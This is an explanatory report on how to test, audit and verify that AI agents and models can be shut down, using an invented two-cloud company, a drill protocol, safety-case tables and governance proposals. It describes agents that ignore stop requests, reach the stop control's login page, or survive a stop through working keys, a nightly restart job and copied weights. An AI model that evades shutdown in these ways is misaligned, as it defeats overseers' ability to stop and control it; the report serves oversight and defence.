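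Nobody knows those proportions for AI emergencies. If an agent can choose when to act, like the one with the maintenance calendar, the stop fails 40 percent of the time and the company's 299 successes are irrelevant.

Repeating a software test under identical conditions may add almost nothing, even about the easy case. The program will usually do the same thing each time, so 299 repetitions are closer to one test than to 299. Varying the conditions is more informative, for example by testing at peak load, during an update, with one cloud unreachable, with the agents' software frozen and with the usual engineer on holiday. The company can run most of these tests on the shadow copy. If the stop succeeds in 29 varied tests with a control plane down, the limit on the failure rate for that condition is just under 10 percent. This is a weaker limit than 1 percent, but it applies to a condition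 in which the stop might fail.

### Combining tests with an argument

Engineers had this problem long before AI. Bloomfield and Rushby explain that critical computer systems typically need to fail less than once in a billion demands. By the 3/*n* rule, showing this through tests alone would take about three billion tests without a failure. Engineers instead combine tests with a detailed understanding of how the system works and what could go wrong. They present the result in an assurance case, a document that sets out their claims, the evidence for each and the reasoning that connects them. When the claims are about safety, it is called a safety case.

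Bloomfield and Rushby consider this level of understanding infeasible for today's AI models, because training produces behaviour that nobody can trace in detail. Conventional programs do not have this problem, which is another reason to keep AI out of the stop control.

Part of a safety case for the two-cloud company might look like this:

| Claim | Evidence | What would weaken the claim |
|---|---|---|
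| The list includes every agent | Suppliers received no orders from unlisted agents in six months | One order from an unlisted agent |
| Either channel can stop everything on the list | Monthly tests of each channel, some with a control plane down | A failed test, or a shared password |
| Agents cannot reach the stop control | Design review and adversarial test | An agent that finds the control's login page |
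| The shops can manage without the agents | A drill in which staff ordered by hand | A shop that ran out of essential stock |

If all four claims are true, a stop order will stop the company's agents without serious harm to the shops. A reviewer should look for gaps between the evidence and the claims. For example, an unlisted agent would not show up in suppliers' records if it started yesterday, or if it reads customers' data and never orders anything. The company could close that gap by also comparing its list with the login service's record of every key in use.

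The last column remains useful after the service launches. *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025) proposes that developers write a similar case before releasing an advanced model. It defines an incident as any event that weakens a claim in that case, and would require developers to report each one within 24 hours. Under this definition, an agent finding the stop control's login page counts as an incident even if no one is harmed, because it weakens the third claim.

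Under this definition, a developer could write claims so vague that no event would count against them, such as "the company maintains appropriate controls". The reviewer should therefore reject any claim unless the developer states what observation would weaken it.

### A test protocol for the two clouds

The following protocol is for an unannounced full drill. Its numbers are placeholders.

1. *Timing.* The tester picks an hour at random within a six-month period. Only one manager at the company knows, and that manager can call off the drill if a shop is about to suffer serious harm.
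2. *Trigger.* The tester starts 12 test agents in Cloud A and eight in Cloud B. They place the same orders again and again with a dummy supplier. In place of a model, they use a simple program that ignores every request to stop.
3. *Clock.* The clock starts at the first repeated order in the dummy supplier's records. It stops when no model server is producing output and no agent is sending commands, according to the records of the cloud operators, suppliers and banks. The limit is ten minutes.
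4. *Residual activity.* At minute 25, the tester compares the company's list of open orders with the suppliers' records. The tester also tries the keys of all 20 test agents, and none may work.
5. *Restart attempt.* While the service is down, the tester runs the company's 2 a.m. job by hand and reboots a machine in each cloud. An engineer then tries to start a model server with an everyday password. Nothing may start.
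6. *Release.* After an hour, the authorised person approves a restart. Two model servers and the 20 test agents stay off for 72 hours, in case something restarts them later.
7. *Pass mark.* The company has to meet every limit, so a fast stop cannot make up for a key that still works.
8. *Retest.* If the company changes a cloud, a queue, the login service, the monitor or the way agents delegate work, it repeats the component tests before launch, and the tester repeats the partial live test within a week. After a failed drill, the tester repeats the whole drill within 30 days.

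The tester should run a second version of the test in which the company stops only the 20 test agents. The other 1,000 agents should keep at least 99 percent of their activity, as the earlier selectivity clause requires.

An invented first result shows why the pass mark has to cover every measure.

| Measure | Limit | Result | Passed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop time | 10 minutes | 9 minutes | Yes |
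| Open orders missing from the company's list | 0 | 0 | Yes |
| Test agents' keys that still worked | 0 of 20 | 3 of 20 | No |
| Model servers that the 2 a.m. job started | 0 | 4 | No |
| Suppliers' records with a match in the company's logs | At least 99.9% | 99.95% | Yes |

The company could truthfully announce that it had stopped all its agents in nine minutes, even though the service would have restarted that night and anyone with a copy of one of the three working keys could still have placed orders.

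Shutdown mechanisms should also be retested after a real incident. The National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* explains that the official practices of October 2026 advise developers to check, before restarting agents, that monitors, logs and shutdown mechanisms work. The practices also suggest replaying the agents' actions to see whether the strengthened controls would have caught them. Replays are useful, but they test only the route the agents took last time. OpenAI's repairs of early July 2026 might well have passed a replay, yet they did not keep the agents off the internet.

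### Confirming a stop from outside

A company gives testers access during a drill, but in an emergency a regulator may have to determine remotely whether the company has obeyed a shutdown order. The regulator could send the model a request, but a refused request proves only that the interface is closed to that account.

Logs are better evidence if the company cannot secretly alter them afterwards. One method is to end each record with a short code computed from the record itself and the code before it. The company sends the newest code to the regulator every minute. If someone later changes or deletes a record, the codes from that point on will no longer match the ones the regulator holds. The logging program should also write a record every minute even when nothing is happening, so that a gap shows it was off.

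This method cannot detect an event that the program never recorded, so the regulator also needs the suppliers' and banks' records, or readings from equipment the company does not control. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) proposes network taps for checking compliance with international rules. Both sides would inspect the taps before attaching them to the links between chips. The taps would then compare the data passing between the chips with the work the operator declares.

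After a selective stop, the company's 40 machines in Cloud A may stay on and do other work, which cannot be identified from power readings alone. The regulator could ask the operator to account for all the machines' time, then rerun a sample of the declared jobs on trusted computers to see whether the results match. Even a small gap in that account matters here. Forty machines provide 960 machine-hours a day, so if verified jobs cover 98 percent, the unexplained 19 hours are enough for one machine to run the model for most of the day. The same gap would hardly matter under a treaty that limits huge training runs. The proposals by Baker and colleagues are closer to that case, since they cover uses of thousands of chips over several months.

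They also warn that people can probably get around the checks based on chips, taps and sensors until research advances much further. Interviews and whistleblower programmes need less preparation, although their success depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal they are. After an ordered stop, an inspector could visit the hall, check which machines are on and interview the engineers separately about what they switched off and when. According to CalMatters, California's plan would extend whistleblower protection to contractors and former employees. This would help because a contractor in the data centre may be the only person outside the company who sees a server come back on.

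### One stopped site and a copy elsewhere

Proving that the model has stopped in Cloud A requires evidence about a known set of machines, but proving that no copy is running anywhere would require evidence about every machine that could run one. Baker and colleagues similarly distinguish checking declared uses of computing from ruling out undeclared ones.

Scher and Thiergart expect hidden data centres to be hard to detect, so they recommend tracking chips from the factory onwards. They also consider it difficult to monitor every copy of a deployed model. They find it promising instead to stop the weights from leaving a data centre and to monitor that data centre closely.

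Most of the evidence that no copy exists elsewhere therefore has to come from before the emergency. Suppose the weights take up 800 gigabytes, and the machines that store them can send at most 10 gigabytes a day to outside addresses. Copying the weights over the network would take at least 80 days, which gives a monitor time to notice. If the logs for that period show no such transfer, the company has a good argument that nobody copied the weights that way. An employee could still carry out a disk, so the company also needs records of who entered the hall and who removed equipment.

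For the two-cloud company, this argument fails at once because it has already given a business customer a copy. A checker can ask the customer to confirm a stop and can inspect the customer's building, but cannot rule out that someone there made another copy. An honest certificate would be limited to what the checker confirmed:

> Between 14:10 and 15:10, no copy of the model ran on the listed machines in Cloud A and Cloud B. The licensed customer confirmed in writing that its copy was off. The checker has not established whether other copies exist.

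A minister who reads only that "the model is off" might lift other protective measures too early.

### Who should do the checking?

The company can test its own shutdown mechanism most often, because it has the passwords and knows the system, but it also has the strongest reason to choose easy tests. In September 2026, six firms, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed a White House commitment that covers independent audits and internal controls. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* describes the arrangement as self-regulation. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are also exploring an industry body modelled on the US regulator that oversees brokers, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Such a body could write a common drill protocol to make companies' stop times comparable.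 But if the developers control its budget, it will find it hard to fail one of them.

A paid auditor has a milder version of the same problem. Rif Saurous of the auditing non-profit METR told a California Senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with AI companies so that the companies keep working with them. An honest auditor can still give a company the benefit of the doubt on a close result, such as a stop five seconds past a ten-minute limit.

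Auditors also depend on the company for access. Hindustan Times' *Companies need to prove their safety measures work* reports that the outside investigators of OpenAI's July incident struggled to get the full dataset and could not query the model involved. For a shutdown drill, the contract should let the tester collect records directly from the cloud operators and suppliers, so that the company has no opportunity to leave anything out.

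California's plan would address the conflict of interest by having the state license auditors. The state could revoke the licence of an auditor that lacked independence or expertise, and it would also consider having officials assign auditors to companies. Assignment is more important than licensing, because a licensed auditor that depends on a company for its next contract still has a reason to be lenient.

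The state could also run the tests itself. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) points out that there are only about five leading developers, so a government could assess them faster and more independently than a new industry of private assessors could. It adds that the testing agency would need enough staff and tools to keep up with every major release. Shutdown drills should need fewer staff and tools than tests of a model's capabilities, because counting running servers is easier than judging whether a model could help someone build a weapon.

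Outsiders may not be able to scrutinize a government's checks, however. Forlini (2026) reports in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* that, in August 2026, the White House had no plans to publish its framework for evaluating AI models. If a state also keeps its shutdown tests secret, outsiders cannot tell whether a pass means that the agents stopped or only that someone read the company's plan.

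The most practical arrangement is probably for the company to run the hourly and monthly tests and for a licensed auditor chosen by the state to run the two full drills. State officials would attend some of the drills without notice, compare results between auditors, and look more closely at any auditor whose clients always pass.

### Can companies keep their secrets?

Companies have reasonable objections to outside testing. A tester could leak the weights or customers' data, and a published description of the stop control could help an attacker disable it.

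A recent experiment suggests that the first concern has a technical solution, at least for tests of a model's behaviour. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite without seeing its weights and without showing Google the test questions. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes how both sides first approved the code that would run. The encrypted weights and questions then went into a protected area of Google's hardware, and only the institute could decrypt the results.

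A shutdown drill can be checked without seeing much confidential information. The tester has to know which machines and agents are in scope, when each one stopped and whether anything restarted, none of which requires reading the model's weights or customers' messages. For example, if the drill stops an agent that places orders for a shop, the suppliers can give the tester the time of each order without revealing what the shop bought.

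The risk that an attacker would learn from published results is more serious, because a failed drill points to a weakness. Keeping every result secret would protect the company's reputation as much as its systems, and customers could not tell a company with a tested stop from one that has only a plan. The rule could separate the result from the method:

> *Publication.* Within 30 days of each full drill, the auditor must publish the date, the stop time, how many limits the company missed and the deadline for a retest. The auditor may withhold passwords, network addresses and the details of any weakness until the company has repaired it, but for no longer than 90 days.

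Under this clause, the two-cloud company would have to report that it stopped in nine minutes and missed two limits. It could keep quiet about the three working keys and the 2 a.m. job while its engineers fixed them.
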